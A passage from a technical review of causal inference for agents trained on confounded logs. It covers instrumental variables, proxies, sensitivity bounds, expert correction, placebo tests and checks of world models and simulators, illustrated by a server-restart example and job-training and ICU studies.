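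The last condition excludes most agents that operate computers, since their actions change the system they work on. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including in multi-step tasks. But the algorithm in their earlier short paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires an agent that always decides optimally. It also does not recover the probabilities for variables that the agent's decision directly affects, which are central to knowing what the agent's actions do.

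*General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that an agent optimising only for immediate results can act optimally without learning how its actions change the state of the world. Good performance on short tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent has this knowledge.

All these results assume an agent that already performs well across many changes or goals, and none shows that training on logs will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if the training data don't determine it, and so can't become robust in their sense. The data in the coin example don't determine the causal model. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that logs alone are enough.

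An agent that experiments after deployment can escape this limit by gathering new data, but the theorem concerns agents that must respond without new data. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that changes their diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so the doctor must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are related. A medical AI that had learned only how to run experiments could not replace the doctor.

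## Instruments, bounds and small amounts of experimentation

When a log omits the reasons for people's actions, a developer has to add information from elsewhere. Some of it may already be in company records, and using them takes little effort but requires strong assumptions. New experiments can rely on weaker assumptions, though they take time and lead to mistakes. The server example can test both approaches because the true effect of a restart is known. A restart raises recovery by 17.5 percentage points, while an estimate from the log without severity shows a drop of 28.5 points.

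### Instruments

An instrument is something that changes which action people take, is unrelated to the hidden factor, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose two engineers work alternate shifts. The first restarts the server for every severe fault and 20% of mild ones, and the second restarts it for 80% of severe faults and no mild ones. Their combined log is the same as before. The rota is unrelated to how severe a fault is, so any difference in recovery between their shifts should come from how often they restart the server.

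| Engineer on duty | Faults restarted | Servers that recover |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70.5% |
| Second | 40% | 67% |

Restarting 20 points more of the faults adds 3.5 points to recovery, so a restart adds 3.5 / 0.20 = 17.5 points.

The general method is two-stage least squares, which Zeng, Nie and colleagues describe in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025). The first stage uses the instrument to predict the action, which here means a predicted restart rate of 60% or 40%, depending on the engineer. The second stage regresses the outcome on that prediction. Because the prediction varies only with the engineer, it does not depend on severity.

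The estimate applies only to the faults that the two engineers treat differently. In this example, the extra restarts are spread evenly over severe and mild faults. If the engineers disagreed only about severe faults, the same calculation would give 30 points, the effect for severe faults.

Small violations can cause large errors. If the first engineer is also better at other repairs, and this adds 2 points to recovery on her shifts, the estimate rises by 10 points to 27.5, because the calculation divides every difference by 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 also magnifies chance differences, so matching the precision of a direct experiment would take about 25 times as many faults. A company could create a sounder instrument by randomly selecting half of cases and showing staff a reminder in those cases to consider a restart. The reminder would be unrelated to severity, although it might still affect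 recovery by making staff look at the fault sooner.

Instruments can also come from outside events. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a model trained on past sales might predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to travel, so the price changes they cause can show how price affects sales.

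### Earlier states as instruments

Imitation methods usually use instruments to learn how the expert responds to a situation. They treat the situation as the cause and the expert's action as the outcome, so the resulting policy shows what the expert would do, but not what the action causes.

The difficulty arises when a disturbance, such as wind, affects several actions in a row. It then influences both the current state, through the previous action, and the current action. A clone will learn part of the disturbance's effect as if it were the expert's response to the state. A state from before the disturbance began can serve as an instrument, because it influences the current state but is unrelated to the disturbance.

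Shao and colleagues, whose airline example appeared earlier, look for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps ago. In words, the policy's errors should average zero whatever the situation was k steps earlier. The method first trains a model to predict how a trajectory continues from that point, then fits the policy to the histories and actions that this model generates.

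They trained policies on 40 simulated trajectories of 500 steps each. In the ticket-pricing task, ordinary cloning earned little more than random pricing, and its squared errors were orders of magnitude larger than those of the new method. The new method's advantage shrank as the disturbance lasted longer, because the state 20 steps ago is a weak predictor of the current one.

A developer also has to know how long the disturbance lasts. Zeng and colleagues found that earlier methods, which assumed that the disturbance affects only two successive actions, did much worse when it affected three. They propose a test that fits a policy using a candidate earlier state as the instrument, then checks whether the remaining errors are independent of that state. In three simulated control tasks, the test identified a valid instrument more than 80% of the time once it had enough trajectories, and about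 90% of the time in the continuous-control tasks. But they prove that the test is useless if every relationship is linear and all the noise is normally distributed, because invalid instruments then pass too.

For office work, the assumption most likely to fail is that the hidden influence fades. An employee rushing to finish before a meeting may take shortcuts from the first click to the last, so no screen in the recording predates the rush. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k generally can't be verified. Their other assumption, that the disturbance is simply added to the action, makes sense for a price or a steering angle but not for a choice between two buttons.

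### Proxies for the hidden factor

A log that omits severity may still contain a proxy, or rough indication, of it. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones. An analyst could split the faults into those with an alarm and those without, compare restarted with unrestarted faults in each group, then average the results. This changes the estimate only from −28.5 to −20.8 points, because severe faults are still more common among the restarts in each group.

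A second alarm, no more reliable than the first, is enough to recover the right answer if the two make their mistakes independently. These are the figures for faults where staff restarted the server:

| First alarm | Second alarm sounded | Server recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| Sounded | 78.4% | 51.2% |

Each extra percentage point in the second alarm's rate goes with a recovery rate 0.75 points lower. The second alarm sounds for 50% of all faults, whether or not staff restarted the server. Extending the line from an alarm rate of 61.5% down to 50% gives 72.5%, the recovery rate if staff restarted every server. The same calculation for the faults left alone gives 55%. The difference of 17.5 points is the true effect of restarting.

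This works because the second alarm and the recovery rate both depend in a straight line on the share of severe faults in a group. The analyst never needs to know how accurate either alarm is. In general, with proxies Z and W,

P(Y | do(a)) = P(Y | Z, a) × P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ × P(W)

where the first two terms on the right are matrices of probabilities. The first alarm must have no effect of its own on recovery, and the second must have none on the decision to restart. The proxies also need at least as many values as the hidden factor. If faults came in three degrees of severity, two yes-or-no alarms would not be enough.

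Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, apply the same formula to imitation. They used real records of intensive-care patients and simulated the doctors' decisions. The hidden factor was blood lactate, a sign of how ill a patient is. The learner had two proxies for it, a noisy measurement and the patient's earlier vital signs. When they changed the measurement noise between training and testing, a clone that relied on the measurement became much less accurate, while their policy remained stable.

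Their policy gains that stability by ignoring the patient's lactate measurement. It acts on the current vital signs alone and chooses what the expert would most often do across the whole population. If lactate measurements are as reliable in use as they were in training, a clone that uses them may well do better.

Sometimes no single log has everything these methods need. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instruments and proxies from several datasets, then chooses a policy using a pessimistic estimate of its value. The developer must also know which relationships are the same in every dataset.

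### Bounds without an instrument or proxy

Even with neither, a log limits what the effect could be. Staff restarted the server in half of all faults, and 54.5% of those servers recovered. The other half might all have recovered with a restart, or none of them might have. If staff restarted every server, the recovery rate would therefore be between

0.5 × 54.5% + 0.5 × 0% = 27.25%

0.5 × 54.5% + 0.5 × 100% = 77.25%

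Without restarts, it would be between 41.5% and 91.5%. The effect of restarting is therefore between 27.25 − 91.5 = −64.25 points and 77.25 − 41.5 = +35.75 points.

This range includes the true effect and requires no assumption about why staff restarted some servers. But for a yes-or-no outcome, such a range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so it can never show that an action helps. Such bounds are even less informative for longer tasks. In the earlier 20-step example, where about one logged trajectory in a million matched the agent's choices, the bounds on the agent's success rate would run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

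An analyst can narrow the range by limiting how strongly hidden reasons could have influenced people. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a common version called the marginal sensitivity model. It assumes that hidden factors change the odds of an action by at most a factor Λ, compared with the odds for all cases with the same record. Λ = 1 means unconfoundedness. The log in the server example records nothing about a fault, and the overall odds of a restart are one to one, which gives these ranges:

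| Λ | Possible chance of a restart for a given fault | Effect of restarting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −28.5 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −46 to −9 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | −52 to +4 |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | −60 to +29 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −64 to +36 |

The right value here is 9, because staff restart the server in 90% of severe faults. An analyst who considered Λ = 2 a generous allowance would conclude that restarts certainly do harm. Nothing in the log would show that this value is too small, so the analyst must choose Λ using what they know about the people who made the decisions. If an instrument gives trustworthy bounds, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* suggests raising Λ until the model's lower bound no longer exceeds the instrument's.

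A cautious policy is chosen for its worst case. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops a way to estimate sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and the chosen limit on hidden influence allow, and then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. In the server example with no such limit, never restarting guarantees 41.5% recovery and always restarting guarantees 27.25%. The cautious choice is therefore never to restart, even though this actually achieves 55% recovery and always restarting would achieve 72.5%. Setting Λ to the correct value of 9 raises both guarantees by a few points but does not change the choice.

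Another cautious rule limits how far the agent can fall short of the better action. Restarting at random in about 36% of faults keeps that loss below 23 points in every world consistent with the log. (The smaller loss of 10.8 points given earlier covered only two particular companies.) Both rules leave out the most attractive option for a cautious company in this case, which is to leave the decision with its staff. The log shows that staff recover 68.75% of servers, and no automatic policy can guarantee as much.

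### Correction by an expert

The remaining options collect new data. One is to train the agent with a live expert, as Ortega and colleagues did. In the best-known version, dataset aggregation (DAgger), the agent trains on what the expert would do in every situation the agent has reached so far, then acts again. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tested the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

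When the agent sees everything the expert sees, DAgger mainly saves data. It makes the worst-case number of mistakes grow in proportion to the length of a task instead of its square, but the agent could in principle learn the same policy from a log that covered every situation. When the expert knows something the agent can't see, as in the box game, even an unlimited log may not be enough. With DAgger, an agent that opens the wrong box finds a frog and the expert then points to the other box, so the agent can learn to switch boxes after finding a frog.

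Vuorio and colleagues give a more serious example. Drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice they can't see. A cloned car without the forecast may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. Under DAgger, the car would sometimes drive fast on ice and the expert would tell it to slow down, so it would learn that its own speed is no evidence about the road.

Swamy and colleagues simulated how ideal versions of both kinds of agent would play the slot machines. The interactive agent eventually matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information, including in settings where the clone never did better than chance. Interaction doesn't help if the feedback carries no information. If someone corrected every payment decision made by an agent in the clerk's job with only "approve" or "reject", the agent would learn only how often similar-looking requests are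 genuine. The useful correction is "phone the supplier", which the agent can follow only if it can make phone calls.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to language models that fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or a larger expert model acted, and the expert acted less often as training went on. Whichever model acted, the expert supplied the answer used for training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, which was 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative training method.

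The result shows that DAgger is practical for long tasks, but it is weak evidence about hidden reasons because the student and expert saw the same files and messages. The best alternative also trained on the student's own trajectories, so DAgger's margin over it measures the benefit of this way of involving the expert and is only weak evidence of the benefit of interaction in general.

Human experts would be much more expensive. A thousand 20-step tasks would require 20,000 answers, many of them about odd situations the expert would never have got into. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger requires a correction at every step, although many actions prove right or wrong only later, and that it treats the expert as always right. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes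 a cheaper method in which the expert takes over at a random point and finishes the task. This loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee but would suit people better, since continuing a task is closer to their normal work than judging each step of someone else's.

### Practice in a live environment

An agent that can practise and see the results may not need an expert. Reinforcement learning in a live environment produces interventional data, because the agent chooses each action using only its own history h and perhaps a random number. Nothing outside h can influence both the choice and the outcome, so

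P(y | a, h) = P(y | do(a), h)

This holds only for a learner with the same history. If a developer later uses the agent's log to train another agent that sees less, the log is confounded again.

In the server example, a company could toss a coin at each fault to decide whether to restart the server. About 230 faults would give it an 80% chance of detecting the 17.5-point effect at the 5% significance level. Restarting at random recovers 63.75% of servers within an hour, compared with 68.75% when staff decide, so about a dozen fewer servers would recover in that time than usual during the trial. That may be worth it to learn that restarting every time would recover 72.5%.

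Long tasks require far more practice. Li, Qiang and colleagues point out that the agent typically gets a single signal of success or failure for a whole trajectory, and that it learns little from comparing several attempts at the same task when all of them succeed or all fail. Fixing bugs suits this kind of training because automatic tests can score each attempt, whereas practising on customers is slower and riskier.

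A confounded log can still make practice more efficient. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the upper bound calculated above to tasks with many steps:

V(s) = maxₐ { P(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) [b + γ max V] }

The first bracket is the recorded result of action a, weighted by how often people took it. The second assumes the best possible reward b and the best possible next state in all other cases. With a single step and no later rewards, the term for restarting is the 77.25% above. During practice, the agent gets a bonus for moving towards states with high upper bounds. This form of bonus doesn't change which policy is best. In simulated robot tasks where the agent lacked some of the information behind the logged actions, this worked better than no bonus and better than bonuses from methods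 that ignore hidden factors. The version for robots uses several approximations, so its values may not be true upper bounds.

Rewards can also make demonstrations useful when they would be useless alone. Suppose a company installs a severity sensor after collecting its log. The agent can now see how severe a fault is, but the logged actions alone don't show whether staff had been restarting after severe faults or mild ones. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that imitation can fail catastrophically in cases like this, where the missing information has no effect on what happens next in the record. They also show that an agent that receives rewards can still use such demonstrations.

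### A few well-chosen trials

When trials are expensive, it matters which ones a developer runs. Li, Bi and Ding (October 2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, add a small number of new trajectories, called probes, to an existing log in order to estimate how well a given policy would perform. They choose the probes to minimise

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d is how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, and q is how often the log and probes together do. Ψ equals 1 when the two match, and becomes very large if the policy often visits something the data rarely contain.

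Suppose a policy spends half its time in each of two situations, but 100 logged trajectories spend 99% of their time in the first. Ψ is then about 25. Five probes that run the policy reduce it to 7.8, while five that go straight to the second situation reduce it to 4.6. Real probes can't always go straight there, so the method considers only paths that the environment allows. It estimates these from the data and revises the plan as results come in.

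The first test was a small grid with a wall between the start and the goal. The log contained 100 trajectories, which rarely got past the wall. The policy's true value was 3.0. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated value, which was 8.8 with the log alone.

| Probes added | Random actions | Running the policy itself | Chosen probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.494 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
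| 50 | 3.866 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.431 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Five chosen probes gave about a hundredth of the error of five random ones, and less error than even 200 random ones. The advantage of chosen probes over running the policy largely disappeared after 50 probes.

The gains were smaller with recordings of human drivers. With 1,000 logged scenarios, the typical error was 0.0382 using the log alone. Adding 50 probes in a driving simulator reduced it to 0.0314 with random probes, 0.0234 when running the policy and 0.0113 with chosen probes. In one of the seven settings, which had a smaller log, running the policy did slightly better than choosing probes.

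This method can correct for poor overlap but not for hidden reasons, because it pools the log with the probes on the assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant. Suppose the server company adds 50 coin-toss trials to a log of 1,000 faults. Pooling them changes the estimated effect only from −28.5 to about −26 points, because the log outnumbers the trials 20 to one. The trials alone would give the right answer on average, but with a margin of error of about 26 points. They would be more useful for checking the log. The log and trial estimates should differ by about 46 points, too much to attribute to chance, so even 50 trials would probably show that the log was misleading.

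### What each option requires

| Addition | What the developer must believe | What the developer must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | It is unrelated to the hidden factor and affects the outcome only through the action | The instrument for every case, and many more cases if it is weak |
| Two proxies | They err independently and have enough values to capture the hidden factor | Both proxies for every case |
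| No-assumption bounds | New cases will resemble the logged ones | Nothing more |
| Limit on hidden influence | The chosen Λ is large enough | Nothing more |
| Expert correction | The expert is right, and the agent can eventually observe what matters | The agent's own runs and the expert's answers |
| The agent's own trials | Mistakes are affordable, and the feedback measures what matters | New outcomes, including failures |

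For most companies with a log like the one in the server example, a small randomised trial looks like the best value, because its assumptions are the easiest to check. Staff could toss a coin only for faults where they are unsure what to do. The result would apply only to those faults, but they are where staff have the most to learn from a trial. For decisions like the clerk's, where trials are too dangerous, recording the outcome of each phone call is the better investment.

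## Placebo tests and sensitivity analysis

A randomised trial can show directly whether a log is misleading. When a trial is impossible, an analyst can still look for signs that unconfoundedness has failed. No test can check this assumption directly, but data can contradict its consequences. For example, if trainees and survey men are comparable after adjustment, training should appear to have no effect on anything that happened before it started. This check is called a placebo test. It estimates an effect that must be zero, so any other result is a sign of bias.

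### Earnings before the programme

LaLonde's comparison of 1975 earnings, described earlier, was a placebo test, although the term was not yet in use. The differences were close to zero with the randomised controls, but Imbens and Xu note that many were large, negative and statistically significant with the survey groups.

Dehejia and Wahba's sample includes an extra year of earnings, which allows a stronger test. Men with the same 1974 earnings, age, schooling, race and marital status should earn about the same in 1975 unless they differ in some other way. Imbens and Xu made this comparison with nine methods of adjustment. If the groups' 1975 earnings match after these adjustments, the main analysis, which also adjusts for 1975 earnings, becomes more credible.

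| Comparison group | Placebo effect in the experiment | Doubly robust estimate | Range of all nine estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CPS men | $265 | −$1,265 | −$1,587 to −$1,097 |
| CPS men, trimmed | $274 | −$1,415 | −$1,689 to −$1,231 |
| All PSID men | $265 | −$2,345 | −$4,347 to −$1,914 |
| PSID men, trimmed | −$210 | −$3,675 | −$4,229 to −$3,456 |

The experimental figures are all within one standard error of zero, while every estimate from survey data is clearly negative. The trainees earned only about $1,530 in 1975, so a placebo effect of −$1,265 means that apparently similar CPS men earned about $2,800. Yet with the same CPS men, the doubly robust estimate for 1978 was within $250 of the benchmark. Imbens and Xu suspect that such agreement has given researchers a "false sense of confidence" in modern methods.

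The failure has two possible explanations. Earnings and employment in 1975 may themselves be important confounders, in which case the main analysis deals with the problem by adjusting for them. Alternatively, an unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, may affect both enrolment and earnings. The first explanation is plausible for the CPS men because of the pre-programme dip. It is less convincing for the trimmed PSID men, because adjusting for 1975 earnings still left those estimates well below the benchmark.

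Imbens and Xu also estimated placebo effects for men with different characteristics. The estimates from experimental data clustered around zero, but those from survey data were consistently negative, so the bias was not confined to a few unusual men.

For the women, the placebo outcome was the number of children in 1975, and the result depended on the method. In the experiment, the trained women and their controls differed by 0.05 children. When the PSID women were the comparison group, regression gave a gap of 0.18, which could be due to chance, while the doubly robust method gave 0.74, too large to be due to chance. Regression also came closer to the earnings benchmark of $821, with an estimate of $808 compared with $1,088 for the doubly robust method. This is only one case, and sampling error could explain the difference.

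### A lottery that passed the test

For contrast, Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players from the 1980s. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote had used the survey in 2001 to study whether people earn less after winning. The major prizes came in yearly instalments over 20 years; 43 people had won more than $100,000 a year and 194 had won smaller instalments. The comparison group was 259 season-ticket holders who had won a single payment of $100 to $5,000.

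These groups could differ even though the lottery draw is random. People who buy more tickets win more often, season-ticket holders may not resemble occasional players, and 49% of winners answered the survey, compared with 42% of the others. The survey covered six years of earnings before the win. Imbens and Xu adjusted for earnings in the first three years, along with characteristics such as age, education and the number of tickets bought, and used earnings in the next three as the placebo outcome.

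| Estimated effect on yearly earnings | Three years before winning | Year of winning and six years after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prize, unadjusted | −$4,580 | −$5,410 |
| Smaller prize, doubly robust | $180 | −$2,490 |
| Large prize, unadjusted | −$330 | −$8,330 |
| Large prize, doubly robust | −$40 | −$8,280 |

Even before winning, the winners of smaller prizes earned $4,580 less than the comparison group, which was a good reason to distrust the unadjusted estimate. After adjustment, that gap disappeared and the estimated effect of winning fell by more than half. The adjusted placebo estimate has a standard error of $540, so the test would almost certainly have detected a bias as large as the estimated effect.

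The result is convincing partly because the lottery did much to determine who won, so the placebo test supported an assumption that was already plausible. In the job-training data, no comparable process separated the trainees from the people in the surveys.

### What a pass or a failure means

All nine methods failed the men's placebo test, which changed the years-long debate LaLonde had started among economists about which estimator to use. Imbens and Xu conclude that once two groups overlap well, the choice of method matters much less than whether unconfoundedness holds. They advise researchers to start by finding out how people came to receive the treatment.

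Passing the test does not prove that the assumption holds. LaLonde's 118 PSID women passed it, yet the estimates based on them were far too high. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about difference in differences. Two groups whose earnings moved in parallel before a programme may diverge afterwards for reasons unrelated to it, and groups that diverged before it may not do so afterwards.

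Bach and colleagues also warn that these tests often have little chance of detecting a problem. If the true bias is $800 and the standard error is also $800, a test at the 5% level will detect the bias only about 17% of the time. Analysts who keep only the analyses that pass will therefore keep some biased ones that passed by chance. Researchers would have to compare many nonexperimental studies with experiments to learn how often analyses that pass also give accurate estimates.

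### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts by accepting that a hidden factor may exist. The analyst then calculates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Soriano, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights*, did this for Dehejia and Wahba's trainees and the CPS men, using the marginal sensitivity model described earlier. Their estimate gives each survey man a weight wᵢ, so that together the survey men resemble the trainees. A hidden factor would make each weight wrong by some factor rᵢ:

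effect = average earnings of trainees − Σ rᵢwᵢYᵢ / Σ rᵢwᵢ, where 1/Λ ≤ rᵢ ≤ Λ

For each Λ, a computer finds the factors that give the highest and lowest possible effects. Suppose two men from the survey have equal weights, and one earned nothing while the other earned $10,000, so their average is $5,000. With Λ = 1.01 the weighted average can rise only to about $5,050, but with Λ = 2 it can reach $8,000.

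Soriano and colleagues estimated that training raised earnings by $1,165. At Λ = 1.01, which allows for a 1% error in the weights, the 95% confidence interval already included zero. An error that small would probably move the estimate by only tens of dollars, so the interval must have almost included zero to begin with. The result therefore mainly reflects how imprecise the estimate is.

The same method gave a very different result for a study of fish and mercury. People who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish in the past month had over four times as much mercury in their blood as similar people who had eaten at most one. The interval did not include zero until Λ reached about 5.5.

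An analyst still has to judge whether a given Λ is plausible. Soriano and colleagues make this easier by writing the error as a product:

error = δ × β

Here δ is the difference in the hidden factor that remains between the groups after weighting, and β is how strongly the factor affects the outcome. The analyst can compare both with the figures for recorded characteristics. In the mercury study, the hidden factor would have to be much stronger than any recorded characteristic to change the conclusion. In the job-training study, a hidden factor could change the conclusion even if it were no stronger than the recorded characteristics and weighting had balanced it equally well.

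Imbens and Xu compared possible hidden factors with 1975 earnings, after dropping men with very high or very low propensity scores. A hidden factor as strong as 1975 earnings would lower their CPS estimate only from $1,900 to $1,871, but it would turn their PSID estimate of $2,500 into −$271. The CPS result seems to contradict that of Soriano and colleagues because Imbens and Xu tracked the estimate itself, whereas Soriano and colleagues recorded when its confidence interval first included zero. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could misjudge how secure the finding is.

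The difficulty for agents is that hidden reasons can affect every step. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a small hidden influence on each decision can badly distort an estimate of how well a policy would do. Importance weights multiply across steps, so their errors do too. If hidden factors can change the odds of each action by a factor of 1.1, the weight of a 20-step trajectory can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

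Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful ranges by assuming that hidden reasons affect mainly one decision. They tested this approach on simulated sepsis patients and on simulated treatment for autistic children. The assumption might also hold for the clerk who phones suppliers, if the call affects only the decision to approve a payment. If the range is still wide, Steier advises against trusting the evaluation until the developer has collected data that resolve the confounding.

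### Placebo tests for agents and world models

Researchers have checked world models for games and robots against randomised actions, and tested a medical simulator against ordinary hospital records. Placebo tests on earlier events, like those in the job-training studies, appear to be only a proposal for agents trained on human logs, although they would be easy to run.

Suppose the server log records the two alarms from the earlier example, and any alarm sounds before staff decide whether to restart. Restarting can't affect either alarm, so a developer can treat the second as the placebo outcome and adjust for the first, much as Imbens and Xu used 1975 and 1974 earnings. When the first alarm was silent, the second sounded in 61.5% of the faults where staff restarted the server and 21.6% of those where they didn't. When the first alarm sounded, the figures were 78.4% and 38.5%. In both cases,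 restarting seems to raise the chance of an earlier alarm by 40 percentage points. Something other than the first alarm must be influencing the decision to restart, and the developer can discover this without knowing about severity.

The test works only because the alarms are related to severity. If the second alarm were broken and sounded at random, the log would pass the test, but severity would still bias the estimated effect of a restart.

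A developer could also run this test on a trained sequence model. Given the same history, the model should assign the same probability to the earlier alarm whether the developer makes it restart the server or leave the server alone. If the probability changes, the model is treating its own action as evidence about the alarm, which is the self-delusion described earlier.

Other placebo outcomes occur in places the action cannot affect. Restarting a server in one city should not affect recovery in another city that shares no equipment with it. If the log appears to show an effect, a regional power problem may have influenced both the staff and the servers.

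*World-in-World* (2025) includes a simple check of this kind for world models. When every command is "forward", the model should produce only forward motion, but some models drifted or invented parts of the scene. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

A placebo can also replace part of the training. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines text-based agents that are trained to predict what they will observe after an action. In one version, a teacher model receives the true next observation. In the control, it receives a mismatched one. If both versions improved the agent equally, the improvement could not come from learning what actions cause.

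### Checking predictions against randomised actions

Developers often test whether a world model uses its action input by replacing the action with a different one. If the prediction gets worse, they conclude that the model has learned the action's effect. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion can be wrong even when the actions came from a randomised experiment.

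Suppose a heater takes an hour to warm a room and usually stays on or off for several hours. A model that sees only the last few minutes can use the heater's next setting as a clue to its setting an hour ago. Replacing the next setting therefore makes the model's temperature prediction for the next minute worse, although the setting can't affect the temperature that soon. In simulations where the actions had no effect, such tests reported an effect in up to 249 of 256 runs with small samples, and in all 256 runs for every model with larger samples.

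Xu and colleagues avoid this by drawing the replacement actions from the rule that generated the real ones. In the heater example, most replacements would then keep the heater as it was. The test statistic is

e = exp S(a) / Σ Q(a′) exp S(a′)

where S(a) is the log of the probability that the model gives to the actual outcome under action a, and Q(a′) is the probability that the experiment would have chosen a′. Suppose a coin toss chose between two actions, and the model gives the outcome a probability of 0.8 under the real action and 0.2 under the other. Then e = 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.6. If actions have no effect, e averages 1, so multiplying the values from successive steps gives a total of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Seven steps like this one would give about 27.

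Video poses a further problem because one action affects thousands of pixels, and a test that treats each pixel as separate evidence multiplies any error the pixels share. Xu and colleagues therefore shrink the total score by several factors fixed in advance and average the results. On DIAMOND, a published world model for Atari games, the averaged version of the test detected the effect of the actions in all 96 trials, while the simple version detected it in none. On recorded robot video, where the researchers had to reconstruct how the actions had been chosen, the averaged version detected an effect in 155 of 159 trajectories. Across three studies of published models, the tests gave 14 false alarms in 26,664 trials with no real effect.

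Detecting an effect shows that the model has learned something about what actions do, but not that its predictions are accurate. The evidence also depended on which states the agent had visited. In four simulated tasks with poles, the evidence about the effects of actions fell by between 67% and 94% for two published models when about half of the steps had been random. An agent that departs from familiar behaviour may therefore be relying on its world model in situations where the model has learned least about the effects of actions.

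A simulator allows a more direct measurement, because the developer can return to the same state and try another action. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, compare the true change in the result, Δ, with the change the model predicts, Δ̂:

error = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

One study compared a model trained on successful demonstrations of two robot tasks with a model trained on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two predicted ordinary states about equally well, but the model trained with noise was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube, and about 48% better when inserting a peg. Two tasks are not much evidence, but the result suggests that a model can have a low prediction error on human demonstrations and still predict the effects of other actions poorly.

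Gaggar and colleagues can't yet run their test on physical robots because they can't reset the robots precisely. Software may be easier, because a developer can save a virtual computer's state and restore it before each action. Xu and colleagues' test doesn't need resets, but it needs the probability that each action would be chosen, which logs of human work almost never provide. A company that randomises some restarts could keep those cases out of the training data and use them for this test.

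### Refuting a simulator with an ordinary log

Developers can sometimes show that a simulator is wrong without randomising any actions. A log cannot prove that a simulator is correct without further assumptions, but it does limit what the average outcome of each action could be (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*). A simulator whose predictions fall outside those limits must be wrong, whatever hidden reasons people had for acting as they did.

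In the server example, the bounds calculated earlier show that between 27.25% and 77.25% of servers would recover if staff restarted them all. The log is therefore enough to rule out a simulator that predicts 85%, but not one that predicts the log's misleading rate of 54.5%, even though the true rate is 72.5%.

Cornish and colleagues extend these bounds to sequences of actions. The width of the bounds, as a share of the possible range, is

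1 − P(people took these actions | the case fits a given description)

Such bounds are usually too wide to be useful for all cases together, so the method also takes into account how a case develops. If doctors gave a series of treatments to 5% of all patients but to 70% of those whose blood pressure followed a certain pattern, using the pattern would narrow the bounds from 95% of the outcome's possible range to 30%.

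The researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They looked at the first four hours of care, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and drug doses each hour. They used 5% of the records to choose which predictions to test, which gave 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements, such as heart rate and skin temperature. They then tested these hypotheses on the remaining records.

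After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found errors in ten of the 14 measurements. They rejected 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of the 94 about sodium. The simulator consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose, so its developers know where to look. When the researchers ignored how patients developed after the start, they rejected only one of 46 hypotheses about chloride and nine of 46 about sodium.

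Comparing the simulator's predictions with the recorded averages would have been misleading. For example, when the simulator predicted blood bicarbonate for two groups of patients, it came closer to the recorded average in the group where the test proved it wrong. The gap was larger in the other group, but hidden differences between patients could have explained that gap.

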